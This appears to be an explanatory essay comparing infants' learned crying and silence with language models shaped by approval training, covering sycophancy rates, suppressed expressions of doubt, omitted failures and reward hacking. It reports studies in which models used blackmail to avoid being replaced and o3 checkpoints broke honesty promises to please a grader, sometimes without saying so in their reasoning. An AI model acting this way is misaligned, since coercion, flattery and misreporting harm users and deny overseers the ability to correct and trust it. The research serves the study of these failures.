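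Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. The public mostly uses apps and websites, where companies may add instructions, memory or safety filters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares 57,000 responses from four models that were sent the same prompts both ways. The table shows how often the responses were sycophantic across the four measures from *ELEPHANT*.

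| Model | Through the API | Through the public interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the version the public uses. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers submitted each prompt to the public interface three times and nearly all their conclusions held in each round. They suspect that the difference comes partly from companies instructing the models to be warm and supportive, but they could not see or change those instructions.

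Averages across the four measures can mislead. DeepSeek's lower figure in the public interface came mostly from the moral conflicts, where it cleared both sides in 43.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 82.3 per cent through the API. But it criticised more indirectly in the public interface, as did the other three models. In an earlier comparison of open praise in long conversations, which Klem and Peters describe, GPT-4o was slightly more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT.

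The test of moral conflicts also allows a rough comparison over time. In 2025, GPT-5 cleared both sides in 22 per cent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 65 per cent. In 2026, tested through the API, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 25 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 82 per cent. The models differ in size and type, so the comparison does not establish that sycophancy is getting worse, but it gives no sign of a general decline. By December 2026, developers had released newer models, whose rates could be quite different.

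Some models already show much lower rates on some tests. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their 14 models no information about the user, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. All 14 probably had some training on human preferences. If so, such training does not by itself determine how sycophantic a model becomes.

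## When infants and models stop reporting trouble

Tests of sycophancy check for signals that approval has encouraged, such as praise for weak work. Approval can also teach a learner to stop signalling. A baby may stop calling at night, or a model may stop mentioning its doubts, and anyone who judges by the signals alone will think things have improved.

The silence is harmless if the trouble has gone too. To find out, a researcher has to measure the trouble without relying on the signal, for example with a heart monitor on the baby or an answer key for the model. To blame the caregiver, the researcher also has to show that a different response would have kept the signal going. Doing all of this in one study is hard, and most of the evidence covers only part of it.

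### Playing distress down or up

Most parents welcome some of a baby's feelings more than others. The psychologist Jude Cassidy argued in *Emotion Regulation* (1994) that infants come to expect which feelings a caregiver will answer, and show more or less of each to match. She started from Bowlby's view that an infant's goal is to stay close enough to the caregiver to be safe. Showing distress openly helps an infant stay close to some caregivers but risks pushing others away. Cassidy followed the attachment researcher Mary Main in calling the infant's adjustment a strategy, though it is automatic and need not be conscious.

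An infant whose caregiver answers most signals sensitively can safely show whatever it feels. Cassidy expected such infants to be upset fairly rarely, but to go straight to the caregiver when they were.

An infant whose caregiver regularly rejects bids for comfort may alienate the person it depends on if it gets angry, and it risks another rebuff if it clings harder. If it plays down its distress, it can at least stay nearby, because its apparent calm signals to the caregiver that it will make no demands. Cassidy thought such infants might also play down joy, because joy invites company, but no study had tested this.

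A 1983 observational study by Escher-Graeub and Grossmann, described by Cassidy, suggests how an infant might learn this. Mothers of avoidant infants joined in play while the baby was content and withdrew when the baby became upset. Mothers of secure infants were more likely to join in when the baby was upset. A learning theorist would recognise the first pattern from the departure experiment, where protests fell when the mother gave attention only while the baby was doing something other than protesting. Both theories therefore predict that the avoidant infant will fuss less. Attachment theory also holds that the infant is still distressed, which counting fusses cannot confirm.

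Cassidy explained the resistant pattern as exaggeration. An infant whose caregiver responds unreliably may become frightened by fairly harmless things and be hard to soothe, because calming down could lose the caregiver's attention again.

The evidence for the two kinds of distortion was uneven. Cassidy could cite several studies of playing distress down, in which avoidant infants or children showed less than they seemed to feel. In one, three-year-olds competed with an unfamiliar adult at building towers. Children who had been avoidant at 12 months looked sad about losing during the game, but tended to smile once it was over and the adult was free to talk. Children who had been secure showed their sadness at that point. The avoidant children had looked sad a moment earlier, so indifference to losing does not explain their smiles.

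To establish that resistant infants exaggerated their distress, researchers would have had to show that the infants expressed more distress than they felt. Cassidy wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to measure this. However, a later review, *Mary Main's concept of conditional strategies*, describes a large body of evidence for both strategies, from infancy to adulthood.

### Heart rate and cortisol in avoidant infants

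An infant who hides distress should still show some sign of it in the body. Researchers have looked for such signs in the Strange Situation since at least 1977, when Sroufe and Waters published work on heart rate. Others tested for cortisol, a stress hormone measurable in saliva.

In 1993, Spangler and Grossmann compared infants' behaviour with their heart rates and cortisol levels. According to Cassidy, avoidant infants cried significantly less than secure infants when their mothers left, but their heart rates indicated just as much distress. Their cortisol levels afterwards suggested that the procedure had been more stressful for them than for the secure infants. They also turned to their mothers mainly when their heart rates were low, whereas an infant seeking comfort would do so when its heart rate was high.

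Zelenko, Kraemer and colleagues (2005), in *Heart rate correlates of attachment status in young mothers and their infants*, found a similar mismatch in 41 infants of low-income adolescent mothers. Heart rates changed in much the same way in every attachment group, but avoidant infants showed less distress and resistant infants showed more. The researchers presented these as pilot data. Heart rate also rises with physical activity, so a fast heart rate in an infant who is busy with toys may not be a sign of distress.

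The cortisol result has held up less well. The largest of these studies, *Infant attachment and stress regulation* (Luijk, 2010), measured cortisol in saliva from 369 infants in Rotterdam before the Strange Situation and about 15 minutes after it. Cortisol rose most in the resistant infants and did not rise significantly in the secure infants or the 70 avoidant ones. Two smaller studies from the 1990s had also found no rise in avoidant infants. Only about half of the Rotterdam families provided all the saliva samples, but the mix of attachment patterns was similar in the rest.

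Luijk suggests that playing distress down may protect avoidant infants from a larger stress response when the stress is mild, or that these infants may be less reactive by temperament. The first suggestion fits the theory, since Bowlby thought avoidance lowers an infant's arousal, but it also makes the theory hard to test. If high cortisol counts as evidence of hidden distress and low cortisol as evidence that hiding it worked, no cortisol result can count against the theory.

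Across studies of children aged one to five, insecure and secure children's heart rates responded almost identically to separation on average. At reunion, insecure children's cortisol response was larger by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These averages are inconclusive about avoidance because they combine avoidant with resistant children. In Rotterdam the resistant children had the strongest response, so the difference at reunion may have little to do with avoidance.

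The zero for heart rate is weaker evidence against hidden distress than it seems, because an infant who hides distress need only be as aroused as other infants while showing less of it. The useful measure is therefore the gap between body and behaviour in the same infant. *Stress reactivity and attachment security* studied two-month-olds during an inoculation. Neither their crying nor their cortisol predicted attachment in the second year, but there was some evidence that infants who later became insecure had a larger mismatch between the two.

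Avoidant infants are therefore probably less calm than they look while the mother is away, but it is much less certain that they remain stressed afterwards. These studies also do not show that the caregiver's responses caused the avoidance, because the infants they compare differed in many ways to begin with. Van den Boom's trial is better evidence of that. She coached a randomly chosen group of mothers, and fewer of their infants were avoidant than those of mothers she had not coached. However, she did not measure heart rate or cortisol to check whether the quiet infants were stressed.

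### Sleep training and the wakings nobody reports

In sleep training, parents deliberately change how they respond to crying at night, and researchers can randomly assign families to it. Movement sensors also record when the baby wakes, whether or not it cries.

*A randomized controlled trial of an intervention for infants’ behavioral sleep problems* (Hall, Hutton and colleagues, 2015) recruited 235 families in Vancouver whose babies, aged about six to eight months, woke at least twice a night on most nights. Half the families attended a two-hour class on infant sleep and received four support calls from a nurse over the next two weeks. The nurses taught daytime and bedtime routines, advised against feeding or rocking the baby to sleep, and introduced controlled comforting, in which parents console the baby for a few minutes, leave the room, and wait gradually longer, up to ten minutes, before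 going back. The other families attended a class on infant safety and received similar calls.

Before the class and six weeks after it, parents kept a sleep diary and the babies wore a movement sensor on the left ankle.

| Average per night | Sleep class, before | Sleep class, after | Safety class, before | Safety class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakings in parents' diaries | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
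| Wakings recorded by the sensor | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Long wakings recorded by the sensor | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Longest stretch of sleep (sensor) | 164 min | 204 min | 168 min | 188 min |

The sensor showed that 97 or 98 per cent of the babies in each group woke at least twice a night, and the average number of wakings was almost the same in both groups. The class worked only according to the diaries, in which 31 per cent of the babies in the sleep group still woke that often, compared with 60 per cent in the safety group.

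The diaries and sensors measured different things. Hall, Liva and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparison of Actigraphy and Sleep Diaries for Infants’ Sleep Behavior*, note that sensors tend to overcount waking, because a baby can move while asleep, and that critics fault diaries for catching only the wakings in which the baby cries. If the diary mostly records calls and the sensor mostly records wakings, the ratio of diary count to sensor count gives a rough idea of how often a waking baby calls. This ratio fell from 38 to 22 per cent in the sleep group. In the safety group it fell from 35 to 29 per cent, perhaps because the babies were getting older.

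Hall and colleagues concluded that many of the trained babies had learned to go back to sleep without signalling, and so had no need to call. The researchers had never aimed to prevent waking, and regarded brief wakings as normal at this age. But a sleep diary would look much the same if a baby lay awake and upset, and had stopped calling because nobody came.

The sensor data help somewhat in choosing between these readings. If the babies had learned to settle themselves, they should have got back to sleep sooner and so had fewer long wakings than the others, but they did not. However, their longest stretch of sleep was about 20 minutes longer after adjustment for how they had slept at the start, with a confidence interval from half a minute to 40 minutes. A sensor that mistakes restless sleep for waking could also hide a real improvement in the number of wakings.

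The parents may have changed too. In the sleep class, they watched a recording of a baby who made noises and opened her eyes while asleep. A parent who has seen this might hear a murmur at night and not write it down as a waking. Parents also knew which class they had attended. Some of the drop in wakings recorded in the diaries could therefore have come from parents counting differently, even if the babies called as often as before.

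Other trials do not clearly repeat the Vancouver pattern. In *Effect of Parental Counseling on Infants’ Healthy Sleep Habits in Brazil*, sensors generally recorded more waking than mothers reported, but counselling made no significant difference to either measure. The sensors typically counted two or three wakings a night, compared with about eight in Vancouver. The Vancouver babies were chosen because they slept badly, but a gap that large is also a reason to treat absolute numbers from sensors with caution.

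### What stress and attachment measures add

A baby who wakes, looks around and drifts off again has no trouble to report. If training removes only the calls that go with such wakings, parents will learn more from the calls that remain. Training would be harmful if it stopped a baby from calling when feverish or frightened. Data on wakings alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, and Hall and colleagues measured neither the babies' stress nor their attachment. They recommended that later trials use video and attachment measures.

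A smaller trial, *Behavioral Interventions for Infant Sleep Problems* (2016), by Gradisar and colleagues, measured both. It assigned 43 infants aged 6 to 16 months to one of three groups. In the graduated extinction group, parents waited longer and longer before responding. In the bedtime fading group, they put the baby to bed later so that it fell asleep more easily. The control group received only sleep education. Shaughnessy, who summarised the trial for family doctors, reports that infants in both treatment groups fell asleep faster, woke less often and had slightly lower cortisol than the controls, and that attachment did not differ between the groups.

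This is mildly reassuring, because constant stress from graduated extinction should have raised the infants' cortisol. But the researchers took saliva in the morning and afternoon, so a baby could have been distressed during the night and back to normal by the morning sample. The groups were also tiny. About one American infant in five is avoidant, which would mean about three in a group of 14. A trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of avoidance, which would add only three more.

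*Five-year follow-up of harms and benefits of behavioral infant sleep intervention* (Price, Wake and colleagues, 2012) followed a much larger group to age six. The study started with 326 children whose parents had reported sleep problems at seven months. The families of 173 of them were offered a sleep programme that included controlled comforting. HealthDay's *No Long-Term Effects Seen for Letting Infants Cry Before Sleep* reports no significant differences between the two groups in child-parent closeness or conflict, attachment, or parents' mental health. Chronic stress affected 29 per cent of the children in the programme and 22 per cent of the others (P = 0.4).

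Price and colleagues concluded that parents could feel confident using these methods. The results make a large, lasting harm unlikely, but they are less informative about a moderate one, because a seven-point difference with that P value implies a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. A child who is healthy at six may also have spent some nights as a baby awake and unhappy without calling.

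Random assignment in the sleep-training research shows that changing what parents did reduced the wakings they reported, but nobody measured whether infants were still distressed during wakings their parents didn't report. By contrast, there is some evidence that avoidant infants are distressed even when they don't signal it, but less evidence about why they don't.

### Doubt that costs approval

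For a language model, a caution such as "I think" or "I'm not certain" can signal trouble with an answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize this signal by choosing the fuller, more confident of two answers even when the hedged one is slightly more accurate, so the model learns to produce what looks like knowledge. The paper bases this argument on how raters work and does not measure the effect.

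*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often models that are now outdated used "strengtheners", which express certainty, and "weakeners", which express doubt. Models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, whereas base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the opposite. A reward model's average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with strengtheners, and −1.86 for statements with weakeners.

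The reward model scored a plain statement well above an emphatic one, so it did not favour confident wording as such. Human raters similarly had no preference for strengtheners, but the answers they chose contained weakeners less often than the answers they rejected. The researchers compared these answers as they found them, however, and a model may hedge most when it is most likely to be wrong. Raters may therefore have rejected more hedged answers simply because those answers were worse.

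Fein and colleagues' 2026 tests avoid this problem because the two versions of each answer differed only in whether they admitted uncertainty. Their results show that newer reward models also score answers lower for expressing doubt, though it is less clear whether the human raters do too.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a dislike could do. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of a set of questions wrong, and at first expresses doubt in 70 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its correct ones. Raters cannot tell which answers are correct, and they prefer the version of an answer that expresses no doubt 60 per cent of the time. As in the example about muscle and fat, optimisation then divides the odds of expressing doubt by 1.5 raised to the power 1/*β*.

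| Penalty *β* | Wrong answers with doubt | Correct answers with doubt | Chance that a doubtful answer is wrong | Chance that a plain answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 5% | 88% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.2% | 93% | 39% |

In the last row, answers given without any expressed doubt are wrong 39 per cent of the time, so users can infer almost nothing from the lack of doubt. The model's knowledge is the same as at the start. A developer who checked only the doubts the model still expressed would find them more accurate than before, since nearly all of them now accompany wrong answers. But the absence of doubt has become a less reliable sign that an answer is right, just as silence became a poor sign that all was well when the infants in the earlier example hid their need.

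Researchers can judge a model's confidence from the probability it gives each answer, as well as from its words. A model is calibrated if, for example, answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. Yao and colleagues did not set out to study calibration, but they found that training after the base stage made models favour their top answer much more strongly, with little change in accuracy on most question sets. Unless the base models had been much too cautious, the later versions must have become overconfident.

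A model that kept sensible probabilities but stopped expressing them would be hiding its doubt, like the avoidant infant whose heart races while its face stays calm. If the probabilities themselves become extreme, the model has less doubt to detect, and the developer needs the correct answers to find its errors. Yao and colleagues' comparison covers all the training after the base stage, including imitation of example answers, so it cannot show how much of the change comes from training on approval.

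### Questions a model does not ask

A model can also report trouble by asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks a model to shorten a report but does not say whether it is for the board or the press. If the two are equally likely and need different versions, a model that guesses will please the user half the time.

Suppose a rater gives 1 to the right version, 0 to the wrong one, and 0.3 to a question, because asking is sensible but leaves the work undone. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, so training favours guessing. If the rater instead waited for the user to reply and judged the finished report, the question would lead to the right version almost every time. Even with 0.2 taken off for the delay, it would earn about 0.8. Whether training favours asking therefore depends on when the rating happens. In the usual comparison of single answers, the rater scores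 the question before the user has replied to it.

This argument is based on how ratings work rather than on measurement, and the closest data only partly support it. Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the user's framing of a problem more often than people did, so models may well ask too few questions. But raters showed no significant preference for such answers, so something other than approval could explain a shortage of questions.

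### Failures left out of a summary

When a model works on a long task, its user may read only the summary at the end. Suppose a model tries ten ways to speed up a program. Nine make no difference, and the tenth makes it faster in a single run. If the summary presents the tenth as a clear success and leaves out the rest, the user will think the work went much better than it did.

A log of the runs would give a measure of the trouble that does not depend on the summary, much as the ankle sensor did for waking.

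Checking the summary against the log could reveal an overstatement, but not its cause. The model may have misjudged its own experiments, for instance by taking a lucky run for a real gain, and sincerely reported its conclusion. Or its working notes may have shown signs of failure that it left out of the summary. Only the second case would resemble an infant who plays down distress. Scientists also overstate their results, and a model trained to predict published papers could pick up the habit before anyone rated its work.

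Approval could encourage such omissions if raters never see the failures, as in the example of the repaired program. Researchers have measured both the penalty for expressing doubt and the lower rate of hedging after RLHF, but the link between approval and admissions of failure is a conjecture. The closest data come from the programming task in which RLHF made incorrect programs more convincing, and they show how the work looked to evaluators, not whether the model reported its faults.

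To test this directly, researchers could ask versions of one model from before and after preference training to write up the same set of finished experiments, some of which had failed. Because the experiments would already be complete, differences in research skill would matter less. The researchers could also ask each version, separately from the write-up, whether each experiment had succeeded. If the later version identified the failures as well as the earlier one when asked, but mentioned fewer of them in its write-up, it would be leaving out failures it could still recognise.

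## Where the comparison between infants and models fails

Several writers have compared training on approval with bringing up a child. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) wanted to explain why children keep behaving as their parents taught them when nobody is there to approve. Their simulated learner moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and one green square. It received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward and a reward of 0.4 from a simulated caregiver for reaching the green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The learner soon stopped going to the green square, since it was still penalized for moving but no longer rewarded for getting there.

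Another learner had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward. Once the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the reward, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning alone. After training with one obstacle, it practised with five and did better than a copy that had stopped learning. In a different task, it kept moving a boulder out of another player's way after the caregiver who had rewarded this left.

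The prediction network needed enough experience. With a twelfth of the data, the learner's predicted reward kept rising while it reached the square less often, and it began moving in loops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that RLHF has a similar structure, because a reward model learns from raters and then replaces them. But their caregiver rewarded only real success, so the learner couldn't please the caregiver without doing the task. The simulation can therefore show what happens when a learner predicts well-placed approval poorly, but it doesn't test the effects of misplaced approval.

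*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) likens RLHF to disorganised attachment, which one influential account traces to a caregiver who both comforts and frightens the infant. Developers reward models for pleasing users, but also for being wary of them, because some users disguise harmful requests. Hryszko argues that a model trained this way appeases users by default and turns to coercion when threatened.

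To test this, Hryszko had four models play an email assistant that discovers the chief executive's affair and a plan to replace the assistant. Each prompt also contained one of three additions: neutral facts about the company, a description of the model as a trusted colleague, or reports that staff had doubts about AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or other coercion in 41.5 per cent of trials with the neutral prompt and 19.0 per cent with the trusting one. The distrustful prompt did not raise the rate. The other three models used coercion in at most 7.5 per cent of trials under any prompt, too rarely to compare the prompts.

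The experiment varied the prompt and not the training, so it cannot show that training created the pattern. The trusting prompt also told the model that nobody was testing or evaluating it, which could have changed its behaviour for reasons other than trust. Hryszko calls the attachment analogy a metaphor and accepts that a simpler explanation, based on optimisation, accounts for much of the data.

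The AI forum essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* proposes that human brains have an innate "approval reward", which makes us feel good when someone seems pleased with us, or even when we imagine they would be. This would explain why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. A robot whose owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever it followed the rules would instead learn something like a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

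If that is right, parental approval works on children partly because of something they already have, and the same approval could teach a machine something different. But the essay's account of the brain is a hypothesis, and language models don't fit it neatly because they learned from human writing and so also imitate some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people. The essay takes no position on whether that imitation will last as models become more capable.

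### Comfort ends a need

A feed ends a baby's hunger and usually the crying that went with it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build this into their definition of reward. They call the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state the drive, and define the reward from an outcome as

reward = drive before − drive after

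Suppose the drive is the square of the shortfall, and a baby is 10 units short of milk. A feed of 5 units cuts the drive from 100 to 25, so it is worth 75. The next 5 units are worth only 25. Another 5 would overshoot the ideal state and be worth −25.

RLHF has no equivalent of satiation, because the reward model scores each answer separately and the thousandth flattering answer can score as highly as the first. In the objective that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the restraint comes from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The size of this penalty depends on how far the answers have changed, not on how much approval they have already earned, and the developer sets its strength. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Gao and colleagues, who found that the gap between a reward model's score and real quality grows predictably as optimisation gets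 stronger. In this respect, approval-seeking is a bigger worry in models than in infants.

The contrast is less sharp for rewards other than food. A baby's wish for company may not fade as hunger does, and children can keep collecting praise long after it stops being useful. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs. She then tipped them from the dustpan back onto the floor to sweep them up again for more praise.

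A reward that runs out would not be a complete safeguard either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents three needs that grew over time and rewarded them for relieving those needs while they learned to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The total relief available in an episode had a fixed limit, and on every layout Metoyer checked, finishing the task could earn more than that limit. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

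The agents never found the best strategy, which was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task. They kept acting almost at random. A small penalty for each reset was enough to get them doing the task again. A baby's crying stays useful partly because only food relieves hunger for long.

### Crying comes before learning

Babies cry from birth, before any caregiver has rewarded them for it. Learning can lead them to cry when they need nothing, or sometimes to stay quiet when they need something, but it starts with a signal already tied to hunger and pain. So a baby who has learned to fuss for attention will presumably still cry when given an injection.

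A language model learned phrases such as "I'm not sure" from text in which people described their own doubts. It may use them mostly when it is likely to be wrong, which a developer can check with an answer key, but this isn't guaranteed. If raters then discourage these phrases, the model has no equivalent of the pain that makes an infant cry. The comparison with infants therefore understates the problem, because rater approval may be weakening an already weak link between the phrases and the model's likelihood of error.

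A model's written reasoning also doesn't fully show what drives its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

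The researchers did this with checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In other tests, two checkpoints discussed the grader in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

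The checkpoints came from training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so released models may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn what its grader rewards by reading about it, then act on this in situations where it has never been rewarded. Infants cannot learn this way and find out which cries work by crying. Approval-seeking could therefore spread to new situations in a way that Gewirtz's account of crying does not cover.

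### Checking the nappy and checking the answer

A parent can check a nappy or take a temperature, but a rater who is short of time may have little except the answer itself to judge by. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seemed to show the consequence of this, since people accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained, even though the models' accuracy had barely changed.

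That evidence is weaker than it looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and reported serious faults. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passages, so it had no way to identify correct answers. The language model saw passages cut so heavily that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

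Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the other changes but went back to the cut passages, accuracy hardly rose above guessing. They repeated only one of the three original set-ups and did not test how well human evaluators would judge the improved model's answers. But the original figures are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and mostly reflect training in which neither the model nor its judge could see the facts.

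The difference between parents and raters therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. A rater can run a program's tests and get a clearer result than most parents get from a crying baby, since adults cannot reliably tell hunger from loneliness by ear. But medical advice or a long historical argument might take hours to check. Approval is most likely to reward the wrong thing when checking takes more time than the rater has.

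### One parent and many raters

Parents usually want what is good for the child, and they live with the results when they misread the child's needs. They may, for example, be up all night with a fever they dismissed. A paid rater who approves bad advice will probably never learn what came of it.

In the theory of honest signals, a chick has a reason not to exaggerate its need because it shares interests with the relatives who would lose food. A model has no such relatives, and training penalises a confident error only if the rater notices it. This matters even if the model is not selfish, because training favours whatever scores well. The lack of shared consequences is another reason to expect more distortion in models than in infants.

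The number of raters has a more mixed effect. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science describes many kinds of care as rooted in particular relationships. RLHF replaces the relationship with something closer to an average, which Christian compares to the approval of a focus group. One rater's quirks have little influence on a model that learns from thousands of judgements by many people.

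Averaging across raters does not remove biases that most of them share, whether those come from a liking for agreement or an inability to check the model's answers. These biases reach everyone who uses the model, whereas a rejecting parent affects one family. Hryszko also lists the lack of a specific caregiver among the limits of the attachment analogy. If a model behaves badly under pressure, there may be no single relationship that caused it.

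### A learner that has stopped learning

Babies in the departure experiment kept learning while their mothers responded to them, but a released model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed during a conversation. Thanking the model for flattery does not train it during that conversation, although the flattery may continue because the earlier messages are still part of the model's input. Users therefore cannot spoil a model one conversation at a time, the way old child-care books warned that parents would spoil a baby.

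Extinction works only on a learner that is still learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's basic learner stopped going to the green square because it kept adjusting after the reward ended. If they had frozen its weights when the caregiver left, it would have kept going there. In the same way, a user who ignores a model's flattery, or objects to it, does not change how the model treats the next user. The fault remains until the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions.

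A slower version of the loop exists when companies collect users' ratings and train a later model on them, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. The delay lets a developer test the new model before anyone depends on it, whereas a mother who hesitates at the door reinforces her infant's protest before she has had time to think. But the delay helps only if the developer tests for the right fault, which OpenAI had not done.

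### Parents change the rule

Parents who respond quickly to a newborn's whimper will expect a three-year-old to use words. Raising the standard for communication gradually may also help a child learn. *Less is More* (2025) describes a simulation in which a caregiver at first accepted vague pointing towards an object, then became less tolerant after each success. The simulated infant learned faster than one whose caregiver was strict from the start.

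A reward model applies the same standard until somebody replaces it. A parent who catches a child emptying the dustpan onto the floor to sweep it again can stop praising the sweeping straight away, but a fixed reward model would give the second sweep the same score as the first. Similarly, suppose raters approved of confident answers when most questions were easy and most answers were right. A reward model trained on their choices would keep favouring confidence after users moved on to harder questions, where more of the confident answers were wrong.

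Developers can change the rule too, by collecting new ratings and training a new reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows the divergence between score and quality, but each round helps less. Developers thus differ from parents in how quickly and easily they can change the rule, and this difference adds to the worry mainly when developers keep optimising against an old reward model.

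Parents also tend to have aims beyond the reward they give. Christian describes incentives in parenting as a short-term tactic that serves those aims, not as the foundation of care. A parent who pays a child to practise the piano hopes the child will one day play without being paid. In reinforcement learning, training maximises the reward, so any aim the reward leaves out has no effect on the result.

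### The model as the caregiver

People often bring their own troubles to a chatbot. Someone who asks whether they were right to end a friendship may want comfort, which puts the model in the parent's place and the user in the baby's. If upset users rate soothing answers highly, training on those ratings will teach the model to soothe more, much as a parent learns to repeat whatever they did just before the baby stopped crying.

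In some respects, the infant is better compared to the user than to the model. The user has real needs, and the model can either help with them or just quiet the complaint, as a pacifier quiets a hungry baby for a few minutes.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one on questions that contained a misconception. The more sycophantic model gave the more validating answer 90 per cent of the time, but it gave the more accurate answer only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the other model. On open-ended questions, the two did not differ significantly in how validating they were. Soothing may therefore do the most harm when the user is mistaken, which is also when the user's rating is least likely to reveal the harm.

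Christian argues that good care sometimes means refusing, and should help people manage without the carer. A parent will take a fork away from a child who is pushing it into a socket, even if the child screams. The parent's concern does not depend on the child's approval at that moment. A model trained only on approval is rewarded for refusing only if somebody rates the refusal well.

Training with rewards could produce a model that has real concern for users or one that only acts as if it does. Both would earn the same score, so the score can't show which one training produced. The method that Højmark and colleagues used offers a partial test. If a model becomes less protective of users as soon as it believes that the grader no longer rewards protection, its earlier protectiveness depended on the grader.

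Treating the model as the caregiver and the user as the infant makes the worry about soothing stronger, but adult users differ from infants. They can ask for blunt criticism, compare the answer with a friend's, or ignore it. They are also entitled to make decisions that a careful parent would not allow a child to make, so a model that overruled them for their own good would be a poor caregiver in a different way.

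### A signal rewarded for its effect

A signal can stop reflecting the state it is supposed to report if responses make the signal more common and depend on the impression it makes on the receiver. This part of the comparison between infants and models does not depend on hunger, attachment or a wish to be liked.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen even when the reward looks sound at first. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts by giving each of the two better answers 49 per cent of the time and the worst 2 per cent. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a misleading feature, such as a flattering tone. If only the worst answer has that feature, with a score of 1, the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The earlier formula for the best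 new probabilities then gives these results.

| Penalty | Worst answer given | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Among the starting model's answers, reward tracks quality fairly well, because the best answer earns more than the middling one and the flattering answer is rare. Mild optimisation therefore improves the model. With the weaker penalty, average reward keeps rising, but the model now gives the flattering answer most of the time, and quality falls well below where it started.

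Something similar can happen to a parent who answers every cry because most cries so far have meant hunger. The policy is sensible at first, but may become less so as the baby learns that crying also brings company. The signal does not have to drift in either case. If flattery earned nothing in the example, the penalty of 0.02 would lead the model to give the best answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

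## Ways of responding that reward accurate signals

Some children with intellectual disabilities hit themselves because it brings an adult's attention. If the adult hurries over, that may strengthen the hitting, but staying away leaves the child hurt and alone. Since the 1980s, behaviour therapists have handled this severe version of the crying problem by finding out what the child gets from the hitting, then giving the same thing in response to a better signal. Researchers have since tried comparable changes to the rewards used to train language models.

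### Finding out what a behaviour earns

A functional analysis is an experiment on one person in which therapists change what follows a behaviour and count how often it occurs under each arrangement. Brian Iwata and colleagues published the standard version in 1982, in a study of nine young people who injured themselves. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* lists the four conditions: attention, demand, alone and play.

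In the attention condition, an adult ignores the child until he injures himself, then responds. In the demand condition, self-injury brings a break from a task. In the alone condition, nobody responds. The play condition, used for comparison, provides toys and company that the child does not have to earn. A child who injures himself mainly in the attention condition is probably doing it for attention, but a child who does it just as much when alone must be getting something else from it. For six of Iwata's nine participants, self-injury was consistently higher in one particular condition.

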